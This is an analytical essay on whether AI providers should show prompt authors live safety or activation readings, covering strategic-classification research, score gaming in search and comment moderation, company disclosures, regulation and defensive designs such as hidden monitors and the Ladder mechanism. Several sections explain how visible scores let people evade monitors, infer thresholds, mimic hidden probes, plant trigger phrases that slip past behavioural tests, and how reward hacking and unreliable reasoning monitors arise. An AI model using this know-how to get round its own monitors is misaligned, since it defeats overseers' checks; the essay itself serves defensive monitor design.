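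If gaming remains cheaper, no cutoff will make people improve when they face the check only once. Repeated checks can help. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, model people who take a series of tests, with larger rewards at higher levels. Faking helps only with the current test, whereas part of any real improvement lasts until the next one. If $c^+$ is the cost of improving by one unit, the long-run cost is

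$$(1 - \beta\gamma)\,c^+$$

where $\beta$ is how much a person values the next round compared with this one, and $\gamma$ is the share of the improvement that lasts. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, the long-run cost is 28 percent of the original. A decision-maker then has a chance of getting people to improve as long as faking costs more than 28 percent as much as improving.

Crammed material is often forgotten by the next exam, but padding stays in the prompt and will work again at the next check if the detector is the same. Prompt authors would have this long-run reason to improve only if the provider changed its detector often enough to make old tricks fail.

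### What does secrecy cost?

Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping scoring rules secret "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. For example, volunteers in Germany collected data from the public to try to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that a secret rule can also cause errors of its own. They define the price of opacity as

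$$\text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

Here $f$ is the decision-maker's rule and $\hat f$ is people's best guess at it. The first term is the error rate when people respond to their guess, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the difference is positive, the decision-maker would have made fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

A small error in guessing the cutoff can lead to many wrong refusals. In the toxicity example, suppose the provider sets the cutoff at 0.1, expecting harmless authors to edit down to it, but keeps it secret. Authors compare results and conclude that the cutoff is 0.11. Those who start above 0.11 edit down to 0.11 and stop, because further edits seem pointless. The provider then wrongly refuses everyone who started between 0.1 and 0.5, or 40 percent of all authors, because the authors' guess was 0.01 too high.

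Ghalme and colleagues used loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, to measure how much accuracy a lender loses by keeping its decision rule secret. Each simulated applicant saw some past decisions, guessed the rule from them and adjusted their application. The loss was about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few decisions and about 4 points when they saw 4,096. When applicants saw few decisions, the lender rejected roughly half of the deserving applicants it would have accepted under a published rule. People with few contacts on the site had less to learn from, so secrecy was especially likely to hurt them.

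These results are a good argument against setting a strict cutoff and then hiding it, but a weaker one against secrecy in general. The simulated lender had already tightened its rule because it assumed applicants would know it. In the toxicity example, a provider with a secret cutoff of 0.5 would make no mistakes if authors couldn't learn anything about it and didn't change their prompts. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy helped. An author whose prompt is refused can usually try again, so guessing 0.11 instead of 0.1 might mean only one more edit.

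#### Hiding part of the rule

A provider could also publish part of the rule and hide the rest. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) assume that people will make a change only if it would get them accepted under every rule the decision-maker might be using.

They prove that hiding only the cutoff has a limited effect. Suppose the provider announces that the toxicity cutoff is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and secretly uses 0.5. Cautious authors aim for 0.1, which only those who start at 0.5 or below can reach. The provider therefore accepts the same people it would have accepted with a published cutoff of 0.1, and harmless authors put just as much effort into edits. A less cautious author who starts at 0.6 could risk an effort of 0.375 on an edit down to 0.45 and be accepted.

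Hikri and Rosenfeld got better results by announcing several complete rules and using one of them. On artificial data, accuracy was 88.4 percent with one published rule, 94.5 percent with two possible rules and 99.2 percent with three. They built the data so that three rules could separate it, so the results show that such gains are possible but not that they are typical.

They also used real employment records with simulated responses, and accuracy rose as they allowed more uncertainty, then levelled off before uncertainty reached the maximum allowed. But when they trained a rule for full publication and made it vague afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. A provider that blurs an existing score may therefore do much worse than one that designs the score and the disclosure together.

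### Rules that change over time

Providers revise their detectors, so authors may know an old rule but not the current one. Two theoretical papers suggest that this gap can hurt the provider. In both, people arrive one at a time, each person can make only certain changes, and the provider's mistakes are counted in the worst case.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) studies a provider that draws each rule at random. When people know only the odds before they respond, the provider can make extra mistakes, compared with the best fixed rule, in proportion to the number of people. The provider can do much better when people see the drawn rule before they respond. If the order of arrivals is set in advance, the extra mistakes then grow roughly as the number of people to the power of two-thirds, so a thousand times as many people produce only about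 a hundred times as many extra mistakes.

The random draw protects the provider from an unlucky or hostile sequence of arrivals. Revealing the draw keeps that protection and lets deserving people see what they have to do to pass.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) compares a published rule with a hidden one. When the rule is hidden, people respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule has $\gamma$ times the weight of the one after it. Hiding the rule can multiply the provider's worst-case number of mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, or, in other circumstances, by the largest number of different starting points that people can turn into the same submission.

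The second penalty can arise without secrecy. Shao and colleagues produce the same penalty under a published rule solely by letting people make pointless changes, even when nothing they could submit would pass. They treat these changes as a stand-in for the mistakes people make when they guess at a rule.

They also assume that some rule would make no mistakes, which is unlikely for prompts. An author can rewrite almost any prompt into almost any other, much as everyone could bring the toxicity reading to zero when edits took little effort. The result therefore doesn't predict how many harmful prompts would get past a hidden monitor, but it does undermine the assumption that hiding a rule can only help the provider.

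### Google's public PageRank score

PageRank is Google's measure of how important a web page is, based on the links that point to it. In 2000 Google began showing a version of the score, from 0 to 10, in a browser toolbar. Search Engine Land's *RIP Google PageRank score* recounts how people who worked on raising sites' search rankings became obsessed with it.

A site could raise its PageRank score honestly by publishing something others wanted to link to. But buying links was quicker, and networks soon formed to sell them. Other people left links in blog comments and forums. Google penalised a network called SearchKing, which sued and lost. In 2005 Google backed a tag called nofollow, which stops a link from passing PageRank, but link spam continued.

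*Beyond PageRank* (Moskwa, 2011), Google's post for website owners, reports that some owners wanted a high PageRank score because people would not buy links from their sites without one. Displaying the score therefore helped buyers and sellers price the links they were using to manipulate it.

By then Google was updating the displayed score only a few times a year and sometimes lowering it for sites it suspected of spam, so it differed from the score Google used for ranking. These changes presumably made the displayed score less useful for gaming, but they also made it less useful to honest site owners. Moskwa points out that owners can't reliably tell which of their changes affected a score that updates so rarely, and advises them to track things like sales and sign-ups instead.

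Google removed the PageRank score from its tools for site owners in 2009. Its toolbar stopped showing the score on April 15, 2016 (Schwartz, 2016, *Google Toolbar PageRank officially goes dark*), but Google was still using PageRank internally in 2020 (Search Engine Roundtable, 2020, *Google*).

It is hard to say how much harm the display did, because there was no similar search engine without a public score to compare with Google. Search Engine Land blames the display for creating the trade in links, but expected the trade to continue without it because people would still know that Google counted links. If so, knowing what Google measured was enough to keep the gaming going, and the score mainly made it easier.

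John Mueller of Google said the score had become less useful as a single metric and was confusing people (Search Engine Watch, *Google is killing off PageRank from its Toolbar*, 2016). Google did not give gaming as a reason for removing the display. But Manber (2008), then the Google vice-president responsible for search quality, wrote that secrecy about its ranking methods had prevented a lot of abuse, though it was not the best protection and Google did not rely on it alone.

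### Toxicity scores shown to commenters

Comment sections are a closer parallel to prompt writing, because people edit their own words in response to a detector. OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for news sites, tested a warning based partly on Google's Perspective scores. The company's own report, *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* (Simon), covers 400,000 comments by 50,000 people in 2020. Half of the traffic went to a group that got a warning when the system flagged a comment. People in that group could edit the comment once before submitting it, a limit OpenWeb set to discourage gaming.

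| Response to the warning | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Posted the comment unchanged | 36% |
| Edited it | 34% |
| Reposted it to test the system | 18% |
| Gave up | 12% |

Of those who edited their comment, 54 percent avoided automatic rejection, or about 18 percent of everyone who got a warning. About the same share tested the system. The proportions were similar when OpenWeb looked at 1.9 million warnings in January 2021, with 33 percent editing and 30 percent posting unchanged.

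Some edits improved the comment, such as by deleting an insult, while others kept the insult and put spaces between its letters. Approval rates were 2 to 4 percent higher among users who got warnings. But the system that issued the warnings also helped decide which comments to approve, so the higher rate could come from politer comments or from better-disguised insults.

#### Asking human raters

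Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021), in *RECAST*, avoided this problem by asking people to judge the edited comments. They built a text editor that showed a live toxicity score from 0 to 100, highlighted the words that contributed most to it, and suggested replacements. Fifty people each edited four toxic comments in an ordinary text editor and then four in RECAST. Another 1,458 people then rated the results without knowing which editor had produced them.

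The toxicity model flagged 9.9 percent of the comments from the ordinary editor and 2.4 percent of those from RECAST, but human raters found the RECAST comments more toxic on average. Raters thought both groups of edits had kept the original meaning about 60 percent of the time, so larger changes in meaning don't explain why the ordinary editor's comments were rated less toxic.

The participants had no reason to cheat, since they were editing other people's comments for a small fee and most thought the tool helped reduce toxicity. But the easiest way to lower the score was to replace a highlighted word, which can leave the comment hostile. One participant found that an affectionate sentence containing a swear word scored 100 percent for toxicity, while "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow" scored 2 percent.

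The study can't show how much of this came from the visible score. RECAST also suggested the replacement words, so participants may have accepted poor suggestions. Everyone used the ordinary editor first, so they may have been more tired or less careful by the time they used RECAST.

RECAST's toxicity model used only the text of a comment, whereas the MIT charts use the chatbot's own activations. RECAST's model, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, processed each word in context, yet people could still lower its score without making the comments less toxic. Activation readings may therefore be no harder to lower by swapping a few words, even though they can reflect a whole prompt rather than a list of bad words.

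## What do AI companies already disclose, and what do the rules require?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all tell prompt authors something about their safety checks, but none appears to offer a live reading of activations in its commercial service. The main rules in the EU and California don't require one. They require companies to publish summaries of how they manage severe risks, but allow them to leave out details that would weaken a safeguard.

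### What prompt authors can see today

OpenAI offers the most detailed scores. Its developer guide, *Moderation*, describes a free service that rates text and images in 13 categories, such as harassment, violence and self-harm. Each category gets a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag. Developers can request scores for both the prompt and the chatbot's reply.

A separate moderation model computes the scores from the text or image, so they are not readings of the chatbot's activations. The chatbot "still generates normally" whatever the scores, and developers decide what to do about a high one. A refusal can set off a flag if it discusses a harmful subject, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot behaved badly. None of the 13 categories covers flattery, so the scores wouldn't help someone writing a companion chatbot detect it.

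Google's filters are closer to a setup that prompt writers could game, because the writer can see the score that determines whether a reply is blocked. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that score each reply in four categories, both for the probability that it is harmful and for how severe the harm would be. The customer sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any reply that reaches it. In one of Google's examples, the filter blocked a reply with a probability score of 0.954 for dangerous content.

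But customers have little reason to game these filters, because they can raise the threshold or turn the filters off. The filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, and Google returns no scores when they are off.

Google doesn't let customers adjust its protections against the most severe harms. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples. When one of Google Cloud's fixed filters blocks something, the prompt's author gets a reason code but no score.

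Google's newer developer interface also discloses less about the adjustable filters. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a blocked request returns an error code and a short message. The example message ends "Please modify your input and retry." People who write prompts on Google's AI Studio website can still hover over a block notice to see the category and the probability.

When a classifier blocks a request or reply, Anthropic names the type of harm but gives no score. The notice shown in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* contains a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when Claude itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. Developers can therefore tell whether a classifier or the model stopped them. This helps honest developers find the problem, but attackers can also use it to learn which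 of the two they still have to get past.

| Service | What the author sees | What it is computed from | Does the provider block on the same score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 13 scores and flags | Text and images | No |
| Google Cloud filters, when on | Probability and severity scores in four categories | The reply (Google doesn't mention activations) | Yes, at the customer's threshold |
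| Newer Gemini interface | An error code and a message | Not specified | Yes, but the author doesn't see the score |
| Anthropic refusal notice | A category and an explanation | Not specified | The author sees no score |

Probes that read a model's activations may trigger some of these block notices. Google has deployed probes for Gemini, and Anthropic ran a probe on Claude's live traffic in December 2025. If a probe caused a refusal, the developer would see the word "cyber" but could not tell that the company had read the model's activations.

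### What companies publish about their monitors

Companies disclose much more about how they build monitors than about how a monitor scores any particular prompt. Google and Anthropic have published their probes' designs and test results, including failures. Anthropic has also published the formula that combines its probe's score with its text classifier's. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* tells blocked developers that classifiers check both prompts and replies, and that false alarms happen.

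OpenAI has published notes on the training data for its moderation model. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data for an earlier version raised a measure of its accuracy on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

AI companies keep private the trained weights of their monitors, most of the thresholds they block at, and the live scores. OpenAI's moderation service does return live scores, but not the threshold for a flag. One user asks the company to publish the threshold so that developers can stop guessing, in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*.

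A threshold is hard to hide from someone who can see both the scores and the ratings. Google sorts its severity scores into bands, and its guide doesn't give the numbers that separate them. But the guide's examples include a severity of 0.285 rated low and one of 0.308 rated medium. These scores are for different categories, but if both categories use the same bands, the boundary between low and medium must lie between those numbers.

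Google describes its scores as rounded to one decimal place, but many scores in its examples have eight, so even a one-word edit will usually visibly change the score.

### What open-weight models reveal

Anyone can compute readouts for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download. Karny and colleagues chose a Llama model small enough to respond in real time, and they say their method generalizes across open-source models. People with a technical background can also use Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring the features inside language models.

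A direction found in Llama can't be applied to Claude or Gemini, because it is a list of numbers that has meaning only for Llama's activations. Another model's activations may have a different number of coordinates, and even if the count is the same, the coordinates won't stand for the same things.

An author could still chart three drafts on Llama and give Claude the one with the lowest flattery reading. This would work to the extent that the two models respond similarly to wording. "Always take my side" probably makes most chatbots more flattering, but Karny and colleagues warn that one prompt can produce different behaviour in different models, or even in different versions of the same model. The drafts might rank in the same order for Claude, but the size of the readings wouldn't carry over, because the chart's scale depends on the extremes the researchers found in Llama.

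A closed service that runs on an open model is more exposed. Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot on Llama and guards it with a secret probe. An outsider can run the same Llama model, collect harmful and harmless prompts, and train their own probe. The two probes will probably give similar scores if their training examples are similar, so the company gains less by hiding its live score. Hiding it may still help, because in *The Model's Tell*, a detector that the attacker had not targeted caught most of the attacks designed to beat a different detector.

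### The EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, one of its three chapters, on safety and security, concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Code's chairs assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, these companies agree to publish summaries of their safety framework and of their report on each model, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report includes a high-level description of the model's safeguards. Companies may leave out details that would weaken a safeguard if outsiders knew them, as well as commercial secrets.

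The EU's AI Office, which enforces these parts of the Act, receives the whole model report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The report must describe every safeguard, its limitations, and how it holds up under attacks such as jailbreaking. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to identify. If letting prompt authors see a monitor's scores made the monitor less reliable, the company would have a similar limitation to report.

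Companies can't count on keeping a weakness secret for long. The Code protects independent evaluators who publish their findings, as long as they follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

The transparency chapter of the Code of Practice applies to all providers of general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers must give documentation to the AI Office on request, and to companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days. The chapter recommends making the documentation public but doesn't require it.

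All of these measures concern documents about a model, not live scores for a prompt. The safety chapter lists "offering tools for other actors to use" as one example of a safeguard, and a provider could perhaps present a readout as such a tool. But the provider is free to choose other safeguards.

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

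### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 also deals with published documents, though it is a law rather than a voluntary code. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The section doesn't require them to show anyone a live score, and the catastrophic risks it addresses are far more severe than a chatbot flattering its users.

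Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The EU's rule on public summaries doesn't require developers to explain each removal, but the EU's regulator gets the full report from the start.

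*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving government the means to check that evidence. It reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and argues that California still needs to strengthen its ability to conduct evaluations. California has also adopted standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An auditor could in principle test a monitor's error rates without the company having to show the monitor's scores to prompt authors.

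### The case for labels

Pataranutaporn wants tools like the MIT chart to become as common as nutrition labels on food. The best argument for this is that people can't rely on their own reactions to notice when a chatbot's agreement is harming them. In MIT's interview, he says people are naturally drawn to affirmation. A chatbot that always agrees is pleasant to talk to, even while it reinforces a harmful decision or makes someone emotionally dependent.

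A laboratory can measure the salt in food, but a flattery wedge is an estimate, and Karny and colleagues validated it against what prompts asked for rather than how the chatbot then behaved. A label with a precise-looking percentage could give prompt writers more confidence than the measurement justifies. This is more a reason to improve the readouts and explain their errors than to hide them.

The MIT chart also differs from a nutrition label in who reads it. Nutrition labels are mainly for shoppers, who can't change the recipe, while the chart is for the person writing the prompt, who can change a few words and check the chart again. This difference hardly mattered in the MIT study, because the author and the user were the same person. It would matter on a site where people publish chatbots for others, because an author might want to make the chart look better without wanting to improve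 the chatbot.

### Should a safeguard depend on secrecy?

Under an old security principle, a defence should still work when the enemy knows its design. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set this out for military ciphers in 1883, with only the key kept secret. Designs leak, and changing a key is much easier than replacing a whole system. Publishing a design also lets outsiders find and report its flaws. On this view, a monitor that works only while nobody can see its scores is weak, and the company using it may not realise that.

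A live score, however, is more like part of the key than part of the design. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 possible combinations. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries, ten for each wheel. The maker can publish drawings of the lock without making it much easier to open, but the clicks make it far easier. A live score similarly lets an attacker see when a failed draft is closer to working.

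Kerckhoffs's principle supports publishing designs and error rates, as Google and Anthropic have done, but it doesn't require companies to publish live scores. It offers little reassurance that hiding the scores will keep attackers out, because nobody has a practical way to guess the key to a good modern cipher, whereas by the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's testers had found a way past every safeguard they tried. Hiding a monitor's score can slow attackers down, but the provider still needs other defences against those who get through.

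### The case for withholding

Anthropic's explanation of one billing rule comes closest to the developers' case for withholding classifier scores. Anthropic usually doesn't charge for a request that its classifiers refuse before Claude has written anything, but it does charge if the category is biological harm, help with building competing AI models, or extracting Claude's internal reasoning. It does this "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". Charging makes each attempt more expensive, and withholding the score probably means an attacker needs more attempts.

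This argument is strongest for biological weapons. If an attacker gets past the monitor, the people harmed will be strangers who had no say in what the company disclosed. Honest prompt writers as a group also lose little if the monitor rarely stops them. Anthropic charges for refusals only in categories where it has measured few false alarms. It doesn't charge for cyber refusals, perhaps because defensive security work often resembles an attack.

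The loss is larger for an honest author who gets a false alarm. Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger the biology classifier. A researcher whose request is refused learns the category but not which sentence triggered the classifier, and pays for the refusal. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's false alarm rate from these notices, which is a good argument for letting regulators or auditors see more than the public does.

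Secrecy can protect a company's business as well as the public. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and its billing rule treats that category the same way as biological harm. The EU's Code and SB 53 also let companies withhold commercial secrets, so a company may redact information for reasons other than safety.

The MIT group and the AI companies mostly address different subjects. The MIT charts cover traits such as flattery, hallucination and empathy, while the scores that companies hide most carefully concern weapons and hacking. Toxicity is the main overlap, and OpenAI and Google already let developers see scores for harassment and hate speech. The danger of helping someone build a biological weapon is a good reason to hide a biology monitor's score, but it has little bearing on whether someone building a companion chatbot should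 see a flattery score.

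## How can a provider show a useful reading and still keep a reliable monitor?

A provider can show prompt authors one readout, block harmful prompts with a separate monitor whose scores stay hidden, and test how the finished chatbot behaves. It can also show less of the reading, or show it only to people who can't edit the prompt. Most of these choices hinder honest authors, usually by making feedback slower or less detailed. Researchers have tested very few of them on live activation readings, so most of the evidence comes from machine-learning competitions, benchmarks and training runs.

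### Hiding the monitor

A held-back monitor is one whose scores prompt authors never see. For example, someone writing a companion chatbot's prompt might see a chart with a flattery wedge computed from activations, while the provider uses a different detector to decide what to block. If the author deletes "always take my side", both scores should fall because the chatbot flatters less. If the author instead finds wording that shrinks the wedge without reducing flattery, the hidden score falls only to the extent that the two detectors make the same mistakes.

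In an idealised case, both detectors' errors follow bell curves and the author chooses drafts by the displayed reading alone. With each error measured in its own standard deviations, the hidden monitor's expected error is

$$E[e_{\text{hidden}} \mid e_{\text{shown}}] = \rho\, e_{\text{shown}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. Suppose the author ends up with a draft whose displayed reading is 2 standard deviations too low. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the hidden score will be 1.6 too low on average. If they correlate at 0.3, it will be only 0.6 too low.

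Whether the hidden monitor still works can depend on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the displayed reading. The monitor would normally catch 84 percent of harmful prompts whose true level is 1 standard deviation above the threshold. Among drafts of such prompts whose displayed reading is 2 standard deviations too low, it catches 66 percent if the correlation is 0.3 and only 16 percent if it is 0.8.

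These are averages over many kinds of error, but an author may rely on a single trick. If padding a prompt lowers both scores equally, a low overall correlation between them won't keep the monitor reliable.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did. They had trained the detectors on similar data, so the difference probably arises because the probe reads activations and the classifiers read text. This is a reason to show a reading from one kind of detector and monitor with the other. But scores also correlate when both detectors are right, so the finding is only indirect evidence about shared errors. Anthropic also kept both scores hidden, so nobody was choosing prompts based on either one.

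Which detector a provider hides also affects honest prompt writers. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so a provider that relied on the probe alone for enforcement would probably interrupt more researchers.

Adding more monitors of the same kind may catch few additional cases. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested five monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs that a nudge had influenced its answer. When the nudge was implicit, the best single monitor caught 23 percent of cases in one setting and 20 percent in another. All five together caught 27 and 21 percent.

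#### Watching the gap between the two scores

A provider can also use a hidden monitor to detect when people have started to game the display. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robots' behaviour, describes a similar check for training runs, in which attempts that passed the judge used in training go to judges the robot has never trained against, and the share they reject is reported. A provider could do the same with prompts. If the hidden monitor flags 20 of every 1,000 prompts with a safe displayed reading in January and 60 of every 1,000 in March, authors may be learning to get safe readings without making their prompts safer. The mix of authors may also have changed, so the provider would learn more by showing the display to a random half of them and comparing the two halves.

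Training experiments show that this kind of gap appears, and that a better visible judge narrows it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against one AI judge and checked the results with a separate panel. The weaker of two training judges agreed with the panel on 76 to 82 percent of decisions. A medical model trained against it improved on an outside benchmark until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, which agreed 92 percent of the time, the model kept improving, though the panel still rejected some of the answers the judge had newly begun to credit. Training applies much more pressure than a person editing a prompt, so the size of these effects won't carry over. But the result suggests that a provider shouldn't display a poor readout just because it also has a good hidden monitor.

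The main drawback for honest authors is a confusing refusal. False alarms will block some harmless prompts whose charts look safe. The authors can't see what went wrong, so they need someone to appeal to.

Refusals also gradually reveal information about the hidden monitor. A provider can slow this down by reviewing prompts in batches and replying the next day. That delay is reasonable when the problem is a flattering chatbot, but the provider has to stop a request about biological weapons immediately.

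### Releasing less of the reading

Showing a band instead of a percentage makes the reading only somewhat less accurate. Suppose a provider uses four bands, each covering a quarter of all prompts. If the scores follow a bell curve, the bands keep about 86 percent of the reading's R-squared, so the flattery reading on the 2025 MIT chart would drop from 0.56 to 0.48. A band is therefore almost as useful as a percentage to someone checking whether a first draft is unusually flattering.

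Bands are much worse for revising a prompt. Most drafts of the same prompt will fall in the same band, so an honest author can't see a small improvement. Someone trying to evade the monitor has the same difficulty, since two failed drafts will usually show the same band. The provider also has to keep band edges away from the blocking threshold, or the display will show exactly which drafts would pass.

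Limits on repeated checks affect honest authors less than attackers. Participants in the 2025 MIT study wrote an average of 1.64 prompts each, so a limit of ten readings a day would rarely have affected them. An attacker who needed 432 readings would have to spend 44 days collecting them, or open 44 accounts to collect them in one day. Limits do nothing when the author can run the same model and readout on their own hardware.

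Delaying the chart limits its usefulness more. A chart that arrives the next day can still serve as a final check, but it can't guide an hour of drafting. An author who has made six edits by then won't know which ones mattered.

### The Ladder mechanism

Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem, because contestants submit predictions, see a score and revise. Kaggle, which hosts many such competitions, computes the public score from one part of the test data and the final ranking from another. The second part works like a held-back monitor. Kaggle also limits how often contestants can resubmit and, to some extent, how precise their scores are.

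Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a more selective rule. The organiser reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Where lower scores are better, $s_t$ is the new score and $\eta$ is the margin, the contestant sees

$$R_t = \begin{cases} s_t & \text{if } s_t < R_{t-1} - \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

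With a margin of 0.05, flattery readings of 0.62, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.54 would appear as 0.62, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.55. (The published algorithm also rounds each new score to the nearest multiple of the margin. With rounding, the author would see 0.60 three times and then 0.55.)

The rule limits how often the display can change. A scale from 0 to 1 has room for fewer than 20 improvements of more than 0.05, so even someone who submits thousands of drafts gets few useful updates. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the reported best score grows very slowly with the number of submissions. With 1,000 test examples, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises their upper bound on the error by about 12 percent, while the same increase can make the error under Kaggle's method ten times as large.

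This guarantee does not cover what a readout fails to detect. A competition score is an average over a limited set of test cases, and the Ladder protects against contestants overfitting to chance features of that set. A readout of a single prompt is not an average over test cases, so there is no sample to overfit. If padding the prompt lowers the flattery reading from 0.62 to 0.50 without changing the chatbot's behavior, the Ladder will display 0.50.

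The Ladder would also be a poor safety display on its own, because it shows the best score so far, not the current draft's score. An author whose latest edit raised the flattery score from 0.55 to 0.80 would still see 0.55. The provider would have to add a separate warning for drafts that got worse, which would reveal some of the information the Ladder withholds.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added random noise to the Ladder's comparisons and to the scores it releases. This lowers the error limit for 10,000 test cases from about 0.046 to 0.025, ignoring constants and logarithms. Hardt also demonstrated an attack that badly biased the original Ladder but failed against the noisy version. A provider that instead added fresh noise to every reading would have to stop people from repeating the same prompt, because averaging 100 readings would reduce the noise to a tenth.

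#### Several traits at once

This kind of protection is harder for the MIT charts because they show several traits. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) compared an attacker who saw an overall score only when it set a new record with one who saw separate scores for each task. The second attacker saw an entry's scores unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on every task and better on one.

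Each entry in the attack used a random rule to decide which of two language models would answer each question. The attacker kept the rules that received favourable feedback and combined them by majority vote into a final entry. Allouah and Duchi then checked whether this entry was a "false winner", meaning that it ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones.

| Average over four benchmarks | Overall score only | Separate task scores |
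|---|---|---|
| False winners | 48.5% | 95.2% |
| Gap between reused and fresh questions | 4.14 points | 8.36 points |

No final entry ranked first on the fresh questions in any trial. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 entries, far more than an honest author would write, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Like the original Ladder, their work concerns limited test sets, so it applies to a chart of activations only by analogy. But the reason for the leak still applies. When a chart shows eight traits, a draft can set a new record on any of them, and the author learns something from each record.

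One proposed remedy, Frontier Ladder, releases new scores only if they beat the earlier ones by a margin under at least one weighting of the tasks. A larger margin produces fewer false winners but hides real improvements. On one benchmark, with a margin of half a percentage point, the false-winner rate was still 66.8 percent with separate task scores, compared with 8.4 percent with only an overall score. It would be easier for a provider to show fewer traits.

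### Testing the finished chatbot

The provider can run the finished prompt through test conversations that the author has never seen and have people or another model grade the replies, so the check doesn't rely on any readout. For the companion chatbot, the conversations might include a user who wants to stop taking prescribed medicine and another who plans to confront an ex-partner at work. An author who only wants to pass can't easily game this check, because most changes that make the chatbot behave well in unknown conversations are real improvements.

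Experiments on automatic prompt writing show why the provider should not disclose the conversations. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 prompts that optimisation programs had edited. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the questions the programs could use for feedback, but by only 5.2 points on unseen questions. Of the twelve prompts that improved on the visible questions, three did worse on the unseen ones, though by only one question each.

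*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports on optimising prompts for AI judges that check clinical notes. The optimised prompts gained five to seven points on a test of 20 consultations, but nothing on a test of 47 others. The researchers used the larger set only twice, to measure the starting prompts before the search and again at the end. The paper also advises keeping all material from one consultation on the same side of the split, because examples that share a transcript reveal information about each other. Similarly, a provider should not put one version of the medicine conversation in its public examples and another in its hidden test.

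#### How many conversations?

A short test can miss a serious fault. If a chatbot encourages a dangerous decision in one conversation in 20, a test of 20 independent conversations has a 36 percent chance of missing the problem. With 60 conversations, the chance drops to 5 percent.

Retries make this worse. If the author can resubmit the same faulty prompt and gets 20 fresh conversations each time, the chance of passing at least once in three tries is 74 percent. With 60 conversations each time, it is 13 percent. Reusing the same conversations creates a different problem, because the author learns something about them from each result. The Ladder's guarantee does apply here, since the result is an average over a sample, but it is far too loose to help with only 60 cases. A provider would do better to replace the conversations regularly and limit the number of retries.

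Testing behaviour is slow because sixty conversations of ten turns each need 600 replies, plus grading, while the MIT chart needs no replies. Karny and colleagues use activations partly because methods that analyse a model's responses prevent quick revision and take a lot of computing power. A provider could let authors use the chart while drafting and run the conversations once, before publication. Honest authors would wait longer at the end but would get the more meaningful result.

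This check is weakest against someone who wants harmful output. They could write a prompt that makes the chatbot behave well unless the user types a particular phrase, which the test conversations are unlikely to contain. The provider still needs a monitor on live conversations to catch this.

### Showing the reading to someone else

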